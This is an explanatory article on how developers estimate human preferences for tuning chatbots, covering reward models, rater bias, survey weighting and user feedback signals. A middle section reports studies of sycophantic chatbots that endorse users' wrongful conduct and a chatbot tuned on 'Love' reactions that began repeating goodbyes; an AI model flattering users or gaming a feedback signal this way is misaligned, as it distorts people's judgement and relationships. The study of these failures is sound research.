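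Raters who share working conditions may also make similar errors, so each additional judgement adds less information. If each group has n raters whose judgements have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of raters is the actual number divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, a workforce of 1,000 provides about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the shift of fδ harder to detect but does not change it.

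Tuning can amplify a small shift in recorded judgements. If exhausted raters raise the share of judgements favouring coffee over tea from 50% to 53%, the gap between a reward model's scores for the two drinks shifts by about 0.12 in coffee's favour. With an ideal optimiser and a KL penalty weight of 0.1, that shift multiplies the odds of the chatbot suggesting coffee instead of tea by about 3.3. With a penalty weight of 1, it multiplies them by only 1.13.

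The arithmetic is sound, but nobody has measured its main inputs for preference raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose their values of f, δ and ρ for illustration. Researchers and journalists have documented strain among content moderators and safety labellers, including repeated exposure to disturbing material, heavy workloads and little support. There is much less evidence about people who compare chatbot answers, so it is an assumption that they are under comparable strain, and another that this strain changes their choices. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesise that strained raters come to favour answers that offer immediate emotional validation.

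Companies that hold the records could test this hypothesis. They could check whether the same rater's choices drift during a shift, or as the share of distressing prompts rises, after controlling for changes in topic, model and instructions. If the choices stay stable, the case that raters' states affect their judgements would be weaker. The formula would still apply to any other tendency that raters share, such as typicality bias, a preference for familiar-sounding text.

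### Guidelines that replace a rater's taste

Developers create a shared shift on purpose when they give raters written annotation guidelines. In the earlier ranking example, users would choose water over coffee in 60% of comparisons. If the guidelines tell raters to prefer the healthier drink, perhaps 95% will choose water. The guidelines influence every judgement, so in the formula f = 1 and δ = 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35. The raters also agree with one another more, so their judgements would score higher on a quality check based on agreement.

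Guidelines are appropriate when the developer wants raters to apply a rule, such as marking an answer with a factual error as worse, because raters' own tastes would only interfere. For "Suggest a drink", however, the developer wants to measure those tastes, and guidelines would replace them with a rule. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* avoided this problem by asking participants which answer they would prefer to receive, without telling them that more personalisation was better. Its finding that people often rejected personalised answers would mean little if the instructions had told them to reward personalisation.

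Raters can record different judgements when the same guidelines are worded differently. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites an experiment in which paraphrasing the guidelines lowered agreement between raters from 0.81 to 0.72 on the kappa scale, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The raters had confirmed that both versions described the same task. The paper also reports a similar drop, of about 0.07, in its own study with ten annotators.

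Short instructions don't solve the problem, because they leave more room for interpretation. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" might mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Each rater could apply their own meaning consistently, so having them repeat their judgements wouldn't reveal the problem. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing raters about how they understood the criterion, or checking statistically whether different groups use it differently. A developer who publishes preference records should also publish the guidelines, because otherwise others can't tell how much of the result came from raters' tastes.

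### Approval on reading and later benefit

Even if the raters are representative, their judgements are stable and the guidelines ask only for their own preference, the records show what people approved of when they read an answer. That may differ from what benefited them afterwards. Chatbots that flatter their users provide the best evidence of this difference.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often 11 leading models endorsed what users said they had done or planned to do. The models did so 49% more often than people did. When a Reddit forum's community had judged the writer of a post to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

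Three preregistered experiments with 2,405 US participants then tested the effects. In two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict taken from the forum and read a single reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. One of these also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants believed it came from a person or an AI. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight turns with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to either endorse or disapprove of their behaviour.

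The table gives the estimated effect of the endorsing version compared with the critical one, in points on scales from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship | Rated quality of the reply | Likelihood of returning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varied tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined conflict, varied source | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
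| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

In every experiment, people rated the endorsing replies more highly and were more inclined to come back, but became less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects on judgement and repair were smallest in the live chats, which are closest to ordinary use. Participants in the imagined conflicts also wrote a message to the other person. In an exploratory analysis, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault in their message, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

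Asking raters to watch out for flattery might not help much. Participants often described the endorsing chatbot as "objective" or "honest". They rated a reply's quality lower when they believed an AI, rather than a person, had written it, but endorsement changed their views of the conflict just as much in both cases. Their quality ratings therefore didn't reflect how strongly the reply had influenced them.

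The experiments compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so part of the difference in ratings may reflect dislike of criticism more than attraction to flattery. Cheng and colleagues found a neutral reply hard to create because participants often read neutrality as mild approval. They collected all outcomes in a single session, so they measured intentions and a written message but not what happened to the relationship. Nobody independently judged who was at fault in the real conflicts, and some participants may have been right not to apologise.

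A developer who collected only the quality scores would conclude that the chatbot that endorsed users was better, and tuning on those scores would make it more flattering. Cheng and colleagues think this has probably already happened to commercial models, though their experiments did not test it. OpenAI did withdraw a GPT-4o update in 2025 after complaints of flattery.

Someone who likes a flattering reply has still expressed a preference, and an assessor measuring immediate approval can use it as recorded. An assessor who cares about benefit needs later evidence, such as the person's answers a week afterwards about whether they apologised and whether they are glad of what they did. Collecting those answers would be slower and more expensive than recording a click, and the records would again depend on who was willing to answer.

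## Estimating preferences from pairwise comparisons

A comparison records which of two answers someone chose, but a preference distribution gives every answer a share. To get from one to the other, a developer has to assume something about how people choose. The usual assumption is the Luce rule, also called the Bradley-Terry model. If a person's implicit preference distribution gives the values p(A) and p(B) to two answers, the person picks A with probability

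$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{p(A)}{p(A) + p(B)}$$

Someone whose implicit distribution is 40% coffee, 40% tea and 20% water would choose coffee over tea half the time and coffee over water two thirds of the time. Choices are random under this rule, but they become more predictable as one option's probability grows relative to the other's.

### What a reward model learns

A standard reward model predicts choices with a formula of the same shape. If its scores for two answers are r(A) and r(B), it predicts that people will pick A with probability

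$$\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

Dumoulin and colleagues prove that if people follow the Luce rule, the best-fitting scores are the logarithms of the implicit preference distribution, plus a constant. The proof is short:

1. The loss on each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the person's actual choice. For any one pair, the average loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true one.
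2. Setting r equal to log p makes every prediction correct at once, so the best fit must match the true probability for every pair.
3. If the probabilities match, so do the odds, which means that e^r(A) / e^r(B) = p(A) / p(B).
4. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(A) − log p(A) = r(B) − log p(B).
5. This holds for every pair, so the difference is the same number C for all answers, and r(y) = log p(y) + C.

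The constant has no effect, because the predictions depend only on differences between scores. For the drinks, scores of 0.69, 0.69 and 0 would fit. Raising e to those powers gives 2, 2 and 1, and dividing each by their total gives 40/40/20.

Dumoulin and colleagues checked this with a simulated person who compared numbers between −10 and 10. The person's implicit distribution had a narrow peak at −2.5 with 40% of the probability and a wider peak at 2.5 with the other 60%. They drew 32,768 pairs of numbers uniformly at random, simulated a choice for each pair and trained a small neural network on the results. The network's scores closely reproduced both peaks.

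That is a lot of comparisons for learning about a single number. In a later experiment with text, the same number of comparisons had to cover sentences of up to 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000. Preference tuning still steers language models reasonably well, and Dumoulin and colleagues suggest that it may not need to capture the whole distribution to do so. If they are right, tuning can improve a chatbot even when its reward model is a poor estimate of its users' preferences.

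The Luce rule is also less plausible for text. Every extra token multiplies a sentence's probability by a number below one, so long sentences have tiny probabilities even under a distribution that produces only long sentences. Dumoulin and colleagues simulated a person whose implicit distribution came from a model trained on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens. Under the Luce rule, this simulated person chose sentences of 20 tokens or fewer over sentences of 30 or more 97% of the time. Correcting for length, by raising each probability to the power of one over the number of tokens, reduced this to 5%. The theorem still holds with the corrected rule if people and the reward model both follow it, but whether people do is an empirical question.

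### Answers that nobody sees

The theorem also assumes that every pair of answers has some chance of appearing. If the developer never offers water, the comparisons show only that users like coffee and tea equally, so a very high score for water fits the records as well as a very low one.

A neural network will still give water a score, but it will base that score on whatever water has in common with the answers people did compare. More comparisons between coffee and tea won't improve the score. This matters in practice because the candidates usually come from chatbots, whose answers to the same prompt can be very similar.

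If the Luce rule held exactly, the developer could leave out some pairs without harm, because the ratio of coffee to tea and the ratio of tea to water together determine the ratio of coffee to water. But under any rule, the developer cannot estimate the preference for an answer that appears in no pair.

### One fitted person for many real ones

So far the comparisons have come from one person, or from people who all share one implicit distribution. In a more realistic population, 40% of users prefer coffee, 40% prefer tea and 20% prefer water. Each user picks their favourite whenever it is on offer and otherwise tosses a coin.

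In this example, 40% of people most want coffee, 40% tea and 20% water, and people whose favorite isn't offered split evenly between the other two. Coffee therefore wins 50% of the time against tea. Against water, coffee wins the 40% who want it and half of the 40% who want tea, for a total of 60%. Tea also wins 60% against water. Under the Luce rule, coffee and tea must then have equal shares, and water must have two thirds of the share of either. The fitted shares are 37.5% coffee, 37.5% tea and 25% water, which differ from the actual first-choice shares.

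Nothing in the comparisons would alert the developer, because the fitted scores predict all three results perfectly. The error lies entirely in the assumed rule. In this population, if a and b are the first-choice shares of two drinks, the first beats the second with probability

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{a - b}{2}$$

A developer who knew this could recover 40/40/20 from the same records, but the result would be correct only because of what the developer already knew about how people choose.

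The error here is only a few points, but Dumoulin and colleagues describe a worse case, in which one person likes iced coffee, another likes hot coffee, and the records don't show who made which choice. The fitted model produces lukewarm coffee, which neither enjoys. In a simplified version with three temperatures, half the people rank iced first, then lukewarm, then hot, and the other half have the reverse order. Every pair then splits 50/50, so the fit gives lukewarm a third of the total even though it is nobody's first choice.

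The same thing happened with sentences. Dumoulin and colleagues mixed choices from two simulated people, one who liked short sentences and one who liked long ones. The tuned model produced medium-length sentences much more often than they occur in either person's distribution. When a single simulated person liked both short and long sentences, the same procedure learned both peaks correctly, so the method failed in the first case because it treated two people as one, not because there were two peaks.

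### Modelling several types of people

Dumoulin and colleagues' repair is to fit several distributions at once, one for each type of person:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sum_k w_k \, \frac{p_k(A)}{p_k(A) + p_k(B)}$$

Here w_k is the share of choices that come from type k, and p_k is that type's implicit distribution. For the iced and hot coffee drinkers, two nearly identical copies of a model were trained together on the unlabelled choices. The copies diverged until each matched a different drinker.

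This fix requires the developer to know the number of types in advance and assume that each type follows the Luce rule. It also failed in the larger experiment with sentences. Dumoulin and colleagues suggest recording who made each choice, or using characteristics such as age or location where these predict people's tastes. Both would make the problem easier but would reduce raters' privacy somewhat.

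Without such information, one comparison per person often isn't enough. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) survey work that applies voting theory to preference tuning. They report that two comparisons per person reveal the full mix of types if people's preferences meet certain structural conditions.

The coin-tossing population shows why. Its pairwise results are identical to those of a population in which everyone follows the Luce rule with the values 37.5/37.5/25. If each person chooses between coffee and tea, and then between coffee and water, 40% of the coin-tossers pick coffee both times, because only the coffee drinkers do so. In the Luce population, the figure is 30% (0.5 × 0.6) if each person's two choices are independent. Asking the second question takes little extra effort, but a developer can't use it to tell the populations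 apart without keeping each person's answers linked.

Asking people to pick the best of three answers also provides more information than asking them to compare separate pairs, and for drinks it would give the first-choice shares directly. But when a prompt has thousands of reasonable answers, a list short enough to read can't give the first-choice shares among all of them. Halpern and colleagues also mention response times as a possible signal of how strongly someone prefers an answer, which the choice alone doesn't record.

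### How the choice of pairs changes the estimate

In the coin-tossing example, the fit matches every pair, so which pairs the developer shows most often makes no difference. A fit usually doesn't match every pair. In the earlier ranking example, tea beats coffee in 60% of comparisons and beats water in 80%. Under the Luce rule, those results imply that people like coffee more than water. But water beats coffee in 60% of comparisons, so no set of scores can fit all three results.

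The fit cannot match every pair exactly, so it matches more closely the pairs that appear most often. The table shows the estimated implicit distribution for the same people under different choices of pairs.

| Pairs shown | Coffee | Tea | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three pairs equally often | 23.1% | 53.8% | 23.1% |
| Both drinks drawn from the chatbot's 60/30/10 answers | 26.7% | 45.5% | 27.8% |
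| No comparisons of tea with water | 25.0% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No comparisons of coffee with water | 34.8% | 52.2% | 13.0% |
| No comparisons of coffee with tea | 11.8% | 70.6% | 17.6% |

Coffee's share ranges from 12% to 35%, although nobody's taste has changed. A published estimate should therefore include how often each pair was compared. Refitting the model to different subsets of pairs is also an easy way to test the Luce rule, since the estimates should agree if the rule holds. Agreement doesn't prove the rule is right, because the coin-tossing population would also pass the test.

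Halpern and colleagues help explain these compromises. With unlimited comparisons between independently drawn answers, and a separate score for every answer, the fit reproduces each answer's average win rate against the answers that people compared it with. It therefore ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count, an 18th-century voting method. The Borda count favors answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some people love and others dislike, which is why tea gets more than half the total in the ranking example.

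Many developers lose more information by recording only the majority's choice for each pair. Tea would then always beat both other drinks, and water would always beat coffee. Fitting a model to those labels would push tea's share towards 100% and put coffee last, although coffee is the first choice of 40% of users.

Real reward models also can't set each answer's score independently. They calculate scores from features of the text, so a change that improves the fit for one pair affects the scores of other answers. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that this can reverse even a unanimous preference. For some sets of answers and people, a model that calculates scores as a weighted sum of fixed features ranks answer B above answer A although everyone prefers A. The proof shows only that such cases exist, not how often they arise in large reward models, which also learn their features from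 data.

### Near-duplicate answers

Including different wordings of the same answer in the candidate set can also change the estimate. In the ranking example, a developer might offer "coffee" and "a cup of coffee" as separate answers, and users might choose between them at random. If every pair still appears equally often, coffee's combined share rises from 23% to 39%, tea's falls from 54% to 40%, and water gets 21%.

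Part of the increase comes from counting coffee twice, but the fitted scores change too. Tea's share falls from 2.3 to 1.9 times water's, although nobody has changed their mind about either drink. This happens because more of tea's comparisons are now with coffee, and tea wins those less often than its comparisons with water.

In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) call such near-duplicates approximate clones. They require that a clone and its original receive nearly the same score, and that adding the clone barely change any other score. They prove that the standard way of fitting a reward model fails this requirement.

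Their remedy gives less weight to answers that resemble other answers in the candidate set:

1. Convert each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar answers lie close together.
2. Define the space of possible answers and assign every point in it to the nearest candidate.
3. Weight each candidate by the fraction of the space assigned to it.
4. When fitting the reward model, multiply the loss on each comparison by the weights of both answers.

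A new clone mostly takes over space that belonged to its original, so the weights of other answers change little. In one of Procaccia and colleagues' illustrations, an answer has a weight of 0.375 on its own, and it and an added near-duplicate have a combined weight of 0.42. They prove that the weighted fit is robust to approximate clones if people's preferences change smoothly as answers become less alike.

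In the drink example, ideal weights would count each coffee wording as half a drink, which restores the original scores. To turn those scores into shares of drinks, the developer must also decide that the two wordings are the same answer and count them once. Otherwise, coffee still gets 38% instead of 23%.

Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on one prompt, "Describe Paris". They used GPT-4o-mini to write the descriptions and to simulate three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard fit, descriptions about romance had the highest average score until the researchers added clones, after which descriptions about art scored highest. With the weighted fit, the averages for all three topics stayed roughly the same.

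The researchers built this case to show the problem, and they say it is not evidence of how common clones are in practice. The theory also assumes many comparisons of every pair, but developers often use each generated answer only once. Halpern and colleagues point out that the weights depend on the embedding and on what the developer counts as the space of possible answers. If the embedding places two opposite recommendations close together because they share most of their words, the method will treat them as near-duplicates.

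### How much satisfaction comparisons can lose

An inaccurate estimate matters less if the chatbot still gives people answers that they like. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the possible loss. They give each person a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer, where u(A) is how much that person values A. The person chooses A over B with probability

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\eta\,(u(A) - u(B))}}$$

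The number η is the sharpness of people's choices. When it is near zero, people choose almost at random, and when it is large, they nearly always pick the answer they value more. (Gölz and colleagues write β for it, but other papers use that letter for the weight of the KL penalty.)

For a given population, distortion is the highest average utility any permitted model could achieve, divided by the average utility of the model the method produces. A method's overall distortion is its worst case across all populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means users could get as little as half the average utility that was possible.

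Some loss is unavoidable because how often people choose one option over another isn't proportional to how much more they value it. Suppose η = 4.6, so people choose an option worth 0 over one worth 1 about 1% of the time. Suppose also that 19% of users value coffee at 1 and water at 0, while 81% value water at 0.1 and coffee at 0. The first group chooses coffee 99% of the time and the second chooses water 61% of the time, so each drink is chosen about half the time. But coffee's average utility is 0.19, while water's is 0.08. If there were many other drinks like water, a method that used one comparison per person could not identify coffee as the best.

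Gölz and colleagues prove that with one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(\eta) = \frac{\eta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\eta}}{1 - e^{-\eta}}$$

when there are many possible answers. At η = 4.6 this is about 2.34, so the best achievable guarantee is about 43% of the highest average utility. Procaccia and colleagues prove a related result about scores. Even with unlimited comparisons from only two people, the output of any method can be arbitrarily far from the average of their true scores.

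The bounds for particular methods depend on whether the tuned model must stay close to its reference model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model, and is equivalent to RLHF in this analysis. Nash learning uses the comparisons directly and looks for a mix of answers that would win or tie, on average, against any other permitted mix.

| Method | Distortion with no limit on distance from the reference model | Distortion with a KL limit |
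|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | More than D(η) and at most D(η)²; at least about η when η is large | Can grow exponentially with η |
| Nash learning | D(η), about η/2 when η is large | D(η) |

These bounds assume unlimited comparisons and treat one prompt at a time. They also assume that the developer draws the two answers in each pair independently from a fixed distribution. If one answer affects the choice of the other, RLHF with a KL limit can have unlimited distortion at any sharpness, but the bound for Nash learning still holds. Each bound describes the worst possible population, so it doesn't predict how a typical chatbot will perform.

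The exponential bound for RLHF depends on a mismatch between the answers in the comparisons and the answers the reference model gives. In the construction applied to the drinks, with η = 4.6, 96% of users value coffee at 1, tea at 0.22 and water at 0. The other 4% value water at 1 and both coffee and tea at 0. Nearly every comparison includes coffee, which water beats 4.9% of the time and tea only 4.6%, so water gets a higher score than tea.

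Ranking water above tea would be harmless if the chatbot could suggest coffee. But if the reference model almost never suggests coffee, and the KL limit keeps the tuned model near it, the choice is mostly between tea and water. Tuning then favors water, even though its average utility is 0.04 and tea's is 0.21. Tea would beat water in 70% of direct comparisons, but these are too rare to affect the fit. Nash learning avoids the mistake because it uses the result of comparing tea and water directly.

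In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a reply presented at ICML 2026, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion. They study RLHF with reward clipping, which limits how extreme the scores can be, and assume that each person chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model. Their bounds use B, an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between how often an answer appears in the comparisons and how often the reference model gives it. In what they call a representative regime of KL strength, the distortion grows in proportion to ηB, ignoring logarithmic factors. When the two frequencies match for every answer, it grows no faster than η, which is the best possible apart from a constant factor.

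The papers are compatible, and Haghtalab is an author of both. Gölz and colleagues had left the matched case open, and their exponential example uses an extreme mismatch. Oko and colleagues show that disagreement between users isn't enough to cause such a large loss. Because B is a logarithm, it is only about 4.6 for a hundredfold mismatch. This supports the statement in the lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that the loss is relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. The result doesn't automatically cover RLHF without clipping, or every strength of the KL penalty.

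Developers can reduce the mismatch by drawing pairs from the reference model, which Dumoulin and colleagues describe as a common choice. Reusing comparisons collected for a different model could increase it. But drawing pairs from the reference model gives less information about answers the model rarely produces. If its answers are split 60/30/10 among the three drinks, only 11% of the comparisons between different drinks are between tea and water. That may be enough to achieve good average satisfaction but too few to estimate the preference distribution reliably. Low distortion also doesn't imply a good match. In the ranking example, a model trained by Nash learning without a KL limit would suggest tea every time, because tea beats both other drinks.

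### What comparisons add to samples

Comparisons can also improve an estimate when the training data already come from the right distribution. In *Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences*, Jourdan, Yüce and Flammarion (2025) analyse a learner who sees pairs of samples and preferences between them, including the case of a normal distribution with an unknown mean.

Suppose the temperatures of cups of coffee follow a bell curve around an unknown ideal, with a standard deviation of 1 degree. A taster tries two of these coffees at a time and always prefers the one closer to the ideal. If the taster prefers a coffee at 61 degrees to one at 59, the ideal must be above the midpoint, 60. Each comparison rules out all temperatures on one side of a midpoint, so the ideal must lie between the highest midpoint known to be below it and the lowest known to be above it.

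With 1,000 pairs, that leaves a range about 0.004 degrees wide on average. Averaging the temperatures of the same 2,000 coffees gives a typical error of about 0.022 degrees. The advantage grows with more data, because ten times as many pairs make the range about ten times narrower but the error of the average only about three times smaller.

The calculation requires a taster who never makes mistakes. A taster who follows the Luce rule sometimes chooses wrongly, so no comparison can rule anything out completely. Comparisons still add information, but ten times as many pairs reduce the error only about threefold. If the taster chooses at random, the comparisons add no information.

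It also matters that the samples and the preferences have the same centre. If cafés serve coffee at an average of 70 degrees because it stays hot for longer, but customers prefer 60, a million samples of the coffee they serve will give a precise estimate of 70. Only the customers' choices can show that they want it cooler, and the developer has to offer them some cooler cups to find this out.

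## Estimating preferences from surveys, behaviour and simulated users

To estimate what people outside the pool of paid raters prefer, a developer can survey a wider population, study what users do in the product, or have a language model answer as if it were a member of the public. Each method requires the developer to assume something about the people behind the data.

### Reweighting a survey

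A survey records what people say they prefer. Some groups answer more readily than others, and developers can correct for this with post-stratification. They estimate the preference within each group, then average the groups according to their size in the target population:

$$P = \sum_g W_g\, p_g$$

Here p_g is the share of respondents in group g who prefer an answer, and W_g is the group's share of the target population.

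In a hypothetical survey, a developer asks 1,000 people whether they prefer long or short answers. Among adopters, the people who already use chatbots, 70% prefer long answers, compared with 40% of non-adopters (both rates are invented). If 95% of the respondents are adopters, as in a typical Prolific panel, 68.5% of the sample will prefer long answers. In a population with 34% adopters, about the share of US adults who used ChatGPT in 2025, the correct figure is 50.2%, nearly an even split.

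To correct the survey, the developer multiplies each adopter's vote by 0.34/0.95, or 0.36, and each non-adopter's vote by 0.66/0.05, or 13.2. One non-adopter now counts as much as 37 adopters, so the result depends mostly on 50 people. The effective sample size shows how much information is left. With w for each person's weight, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1000^2}{950 \times 0.358^2 + 50 \times 13.2^2} \approx 113$$

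Weighting raises the typical random error from about 1.5 percentage points to nearly 5, but it is still worthwhile because the unweighted figure was 18 points off. If the developer had recruited 500 people from each group, the weighted votes would have carried as much information as 907 equally weighted ones. It is therefore better to recruit more non-adopters before the survey than to give a few of them large weights afterwards.

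In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) used post-stratification to adjust the results of 23,404 people's votes on chatbots to match US and British census demographics. Their model also uses partial pooling, which moves the estimates for small groups towards the overall average. This reduces random error but can understate how much a small group's preferences differ from that average.

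Weighting cannot correct for traits that nobody recorded. Petrova and colleagues' model includes age, ethnicity and politics, and they recruited all participants through Prolific. If adopters and non-adopters of the same age, ethnicity and politics want different answers, the census weights will not correct the error from recruiting too many or too few adopters.

Even recording the right trait may not be enough. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), which applies post-stratification to web pages, states that the method assumes researchers know the make-up of the target population and that the sampled members of each group resemble the rest of that group. An online panel could easily break the second assumption. Suppose half of all non-adopters never do online tasks, and only 25% of those people prefer long answers. The true share of the population that prefers long answers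 is then about 45%, but the weighted survey still gives 50.2% because nobody who avoids online tasks took part.

### What a click shows

Product logs don't require recruiting people, but they record actions instead of opinions. Suppose the drink chatbot shows buttons for coffee, tea and water, in that order from the top. Half the users tap the top button without reading, and the other half tap what they want. If users' first choices are 40% coffee, 40% tea and 20% water, the logged taps will be 70% coffee, 20% tea and 10% water. A developer who knows how many people tap without reading can recover the original shares, but one who counts every tap as a choice will conclude that coffee is even more popular than the training data suggested.

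A click is evidence of a preference only under some model of the person clicking. The usual model is that people do what they want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that this assumption can mislead even a platform whose only aim is to make its users happy. They compare the platform to a party host whose guest has just emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will move the bowl out of reach.

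In their model, a user views a series of items, such as videos. After each item, the user still wants more with probability q. Once the user has had enough, impulse carries them on to another item with probability p each time. Let v be the average value of an item the user wants, and W the value of whatever else they could be doing. The expected number of items viewed, T, and the expected net benefit to the user, S, are

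$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad S = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

as long as S is not negative. If it would be, the user stays away.

Take v = 2 and W = 1, and compare two video feeds:

| Feed | q | p | Videos wanted | Videos watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfying | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Hard to put down | 0.83 | 0.80 | 6 | 10 | 2 |

The average session is the same length on both feeds, so a platform that measures only session length would rate them equally, even though one benefits users five times as much.

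Optimising for session length makes matters worse. Suppose the platform starts with the satisfying feed and makes its videos steadily harder to stop watching, but no better. Sessions grow from 10 videos to 20 while the net benefit falls from 10 to zero. Every test of session length would show an improvement up to this point, but if the platform made the videos slightly harder still to stop watching, the user would quit altogether.

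Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to find out which kind of content a platform has. If users of the second feed say they wanted to watch 6 videos and the log records 10, the platform can infer that 4 were unwanted. It could also check whether people report more satisfaction after longer sessions. Surveys produce far less data than logs, but the platform needs only enough answers to learn how to interpret the logs.

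Kleinberg and colleagues did not test this theory of behaviour on a real platform. They also treat a person's considered preferences as the real ones, which someone who enjoys an aimless evening of videos might dispute. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) adds the complication that people who know a platform learns from their behaviour may skip something tempting so that the platform stops showing it to them.

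Some systems handle this uncertainty by requiring more evidence. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) never infers a preference from a single skipped item, because the user may just have been busy. It adds a long-term preference to a user's profile only when its support reaches a threshold of 20 for explicit evidence or 50 for implicit evidence. This is a sensible guard against accidental behaviour, but a habit the user would rather not have will still pass any threshold if it is repeated often enough.

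### Feedback from chatbot users

A thumbs-up is more deliberate than a click, but it also needs interpreting. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of tuning chatbots in live use, reports that users often gave no thumbs-up to a clarifying question but reacted to the final answer. Models that predicted thumbs-up therefore scored wordy replies above useful questions. Users also tended to react at the end of a conversation, when thanks and flattery are common.

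*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot optimised for one of these signals, "Love" reactions, which users had often given to messages such as "bye, sending love!" In the most strongly tuned version, the share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and some responses repeated it over and over. Users had presumably liked the goodbyes as the end of a pleasant conversation and did not want to hear them more often.

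Developers can also ask users to compare answers. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two replies to their question and asks which is better. Unlike a hired rater, the user knows what they wanted to find out, but they have no particular reason to read both replies. The platform also can't easily repeat questions to test whether a user's choices are consistent, because users write their own questions.

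Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose drawing the two replies from different models, one stronger than the other. Attentive users should pick the stronger model's reply more often, while people who choose at random will pick it half the time. If μ is the rate at which fully attentive users pick the stronger model, and η is a particular user's attentiveness on a scale from 0 to 1, then

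$$P(\text{picks the stronger model}) = \frac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

With μ = 0.8, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 80% of the time, and a user with η = 0.5 picks it 65% of the time.

Nobody can observe η directly, so Cai and Li estimate it by expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating each user's attentiveness and estimating how attentiveness varies across users. In a simple version with two types of user, it works like this:

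1. Start with a guess, such as that half the users are fully attentive and half choose at random.
2. Use each person's record to calculate the probability that they are attentive. With μ = 0.8, someone who picked the stronger model 16 times out of 20 is 98% likely to be attentive. The figure is 75% for 14 times and 1% for 10 times.
3. Average these probabilities across all users to get a better estimate of the share who are attentive.
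4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate settles, then keep the votes of users who are probably attentive.

The votes alone cannot separate attentiveness from model quality. If someone picks the stronger model 60% of the time, they could be fully attentive with μ = 0.6, or mostly guessing with η = 0.2 and μ = 1. Cai and Li's main analysis therefore assumes that μ is known and the same for everyone. They suggest estimating it by having engineers or language experts label a few dozen examples.

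The filtering method was tested on 400 simulated users who made 50 comparisons each, with a reward model used to determine which reply an attentive user would choose. The main experiments kept the 80% of users who seemed most attentive. Tuning on their votes instead of everyone's raised the tuned model's win rate against the untuned model by 1 to 6 percentage points. Filtering made no difference when both replies in a comparison came from the same model.

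The method's biggest problem may be that it can class users with minority tastes as inattentive. The simulation could not reveal this because a single reward model supplied the taste of every attentive user, whereas real users' tastes differ. Suppose the stronger model writes detailed replies and the weaker one writes brief replies. If 80% of users always prefer detail and 20% always prefer brevity, μ is 0.8 even though everyone is paying attention. The method would class the whole minority as inattentive, and the remaining votes would be unanimous for detail. Cai and Li suggest grouping users when μ differs between them, which would help if the groups matched people's tastes.

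### What image makers leave behind

Image tools offer richer records because people use them to make things. *ImageGem* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025) collects the public activity of 57,000 users of Civitai, an image-sharing site. It contains about 5 million images, 3 million prompts and 242,000 LoRAs, small add-ons that users train to give an image generator a particular style or subject.

Usage records provide a good deal of information about people's habits. Guo and colleagues used each person's history to predict which LoRA they would use next, out of more than 53,000. The best of the methods they compared put the right one among its top ten suggestions 18% of the time. But the LoRA someone uses next may not be the one they would like most, especially if they have seen only a small part of what is available.

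ImageGem gives the total number of thumbs-up, hearts and other reactions for each image but not who left them, so these totals cannot show whether two images appealed to the same people. Researchers therefore have to infer individual taste from the images each person made. About 35% of those images are ambiguous evidence of taste, because LoRA makers produced them to show off their own add-ons.

Guo and colleagues did not use the likes to tune an image generator either. They grouped similar prompts and paired images that scored high and low on HPSv2, an automated measure of human preference. The generator tuned on these pairs scored higher on HPSv2 than one tuned on pairs that people had labelled, but that result is weak evidence of what Civitai's users like. Guo and colleagues leave the use of those users' feedback to future work.

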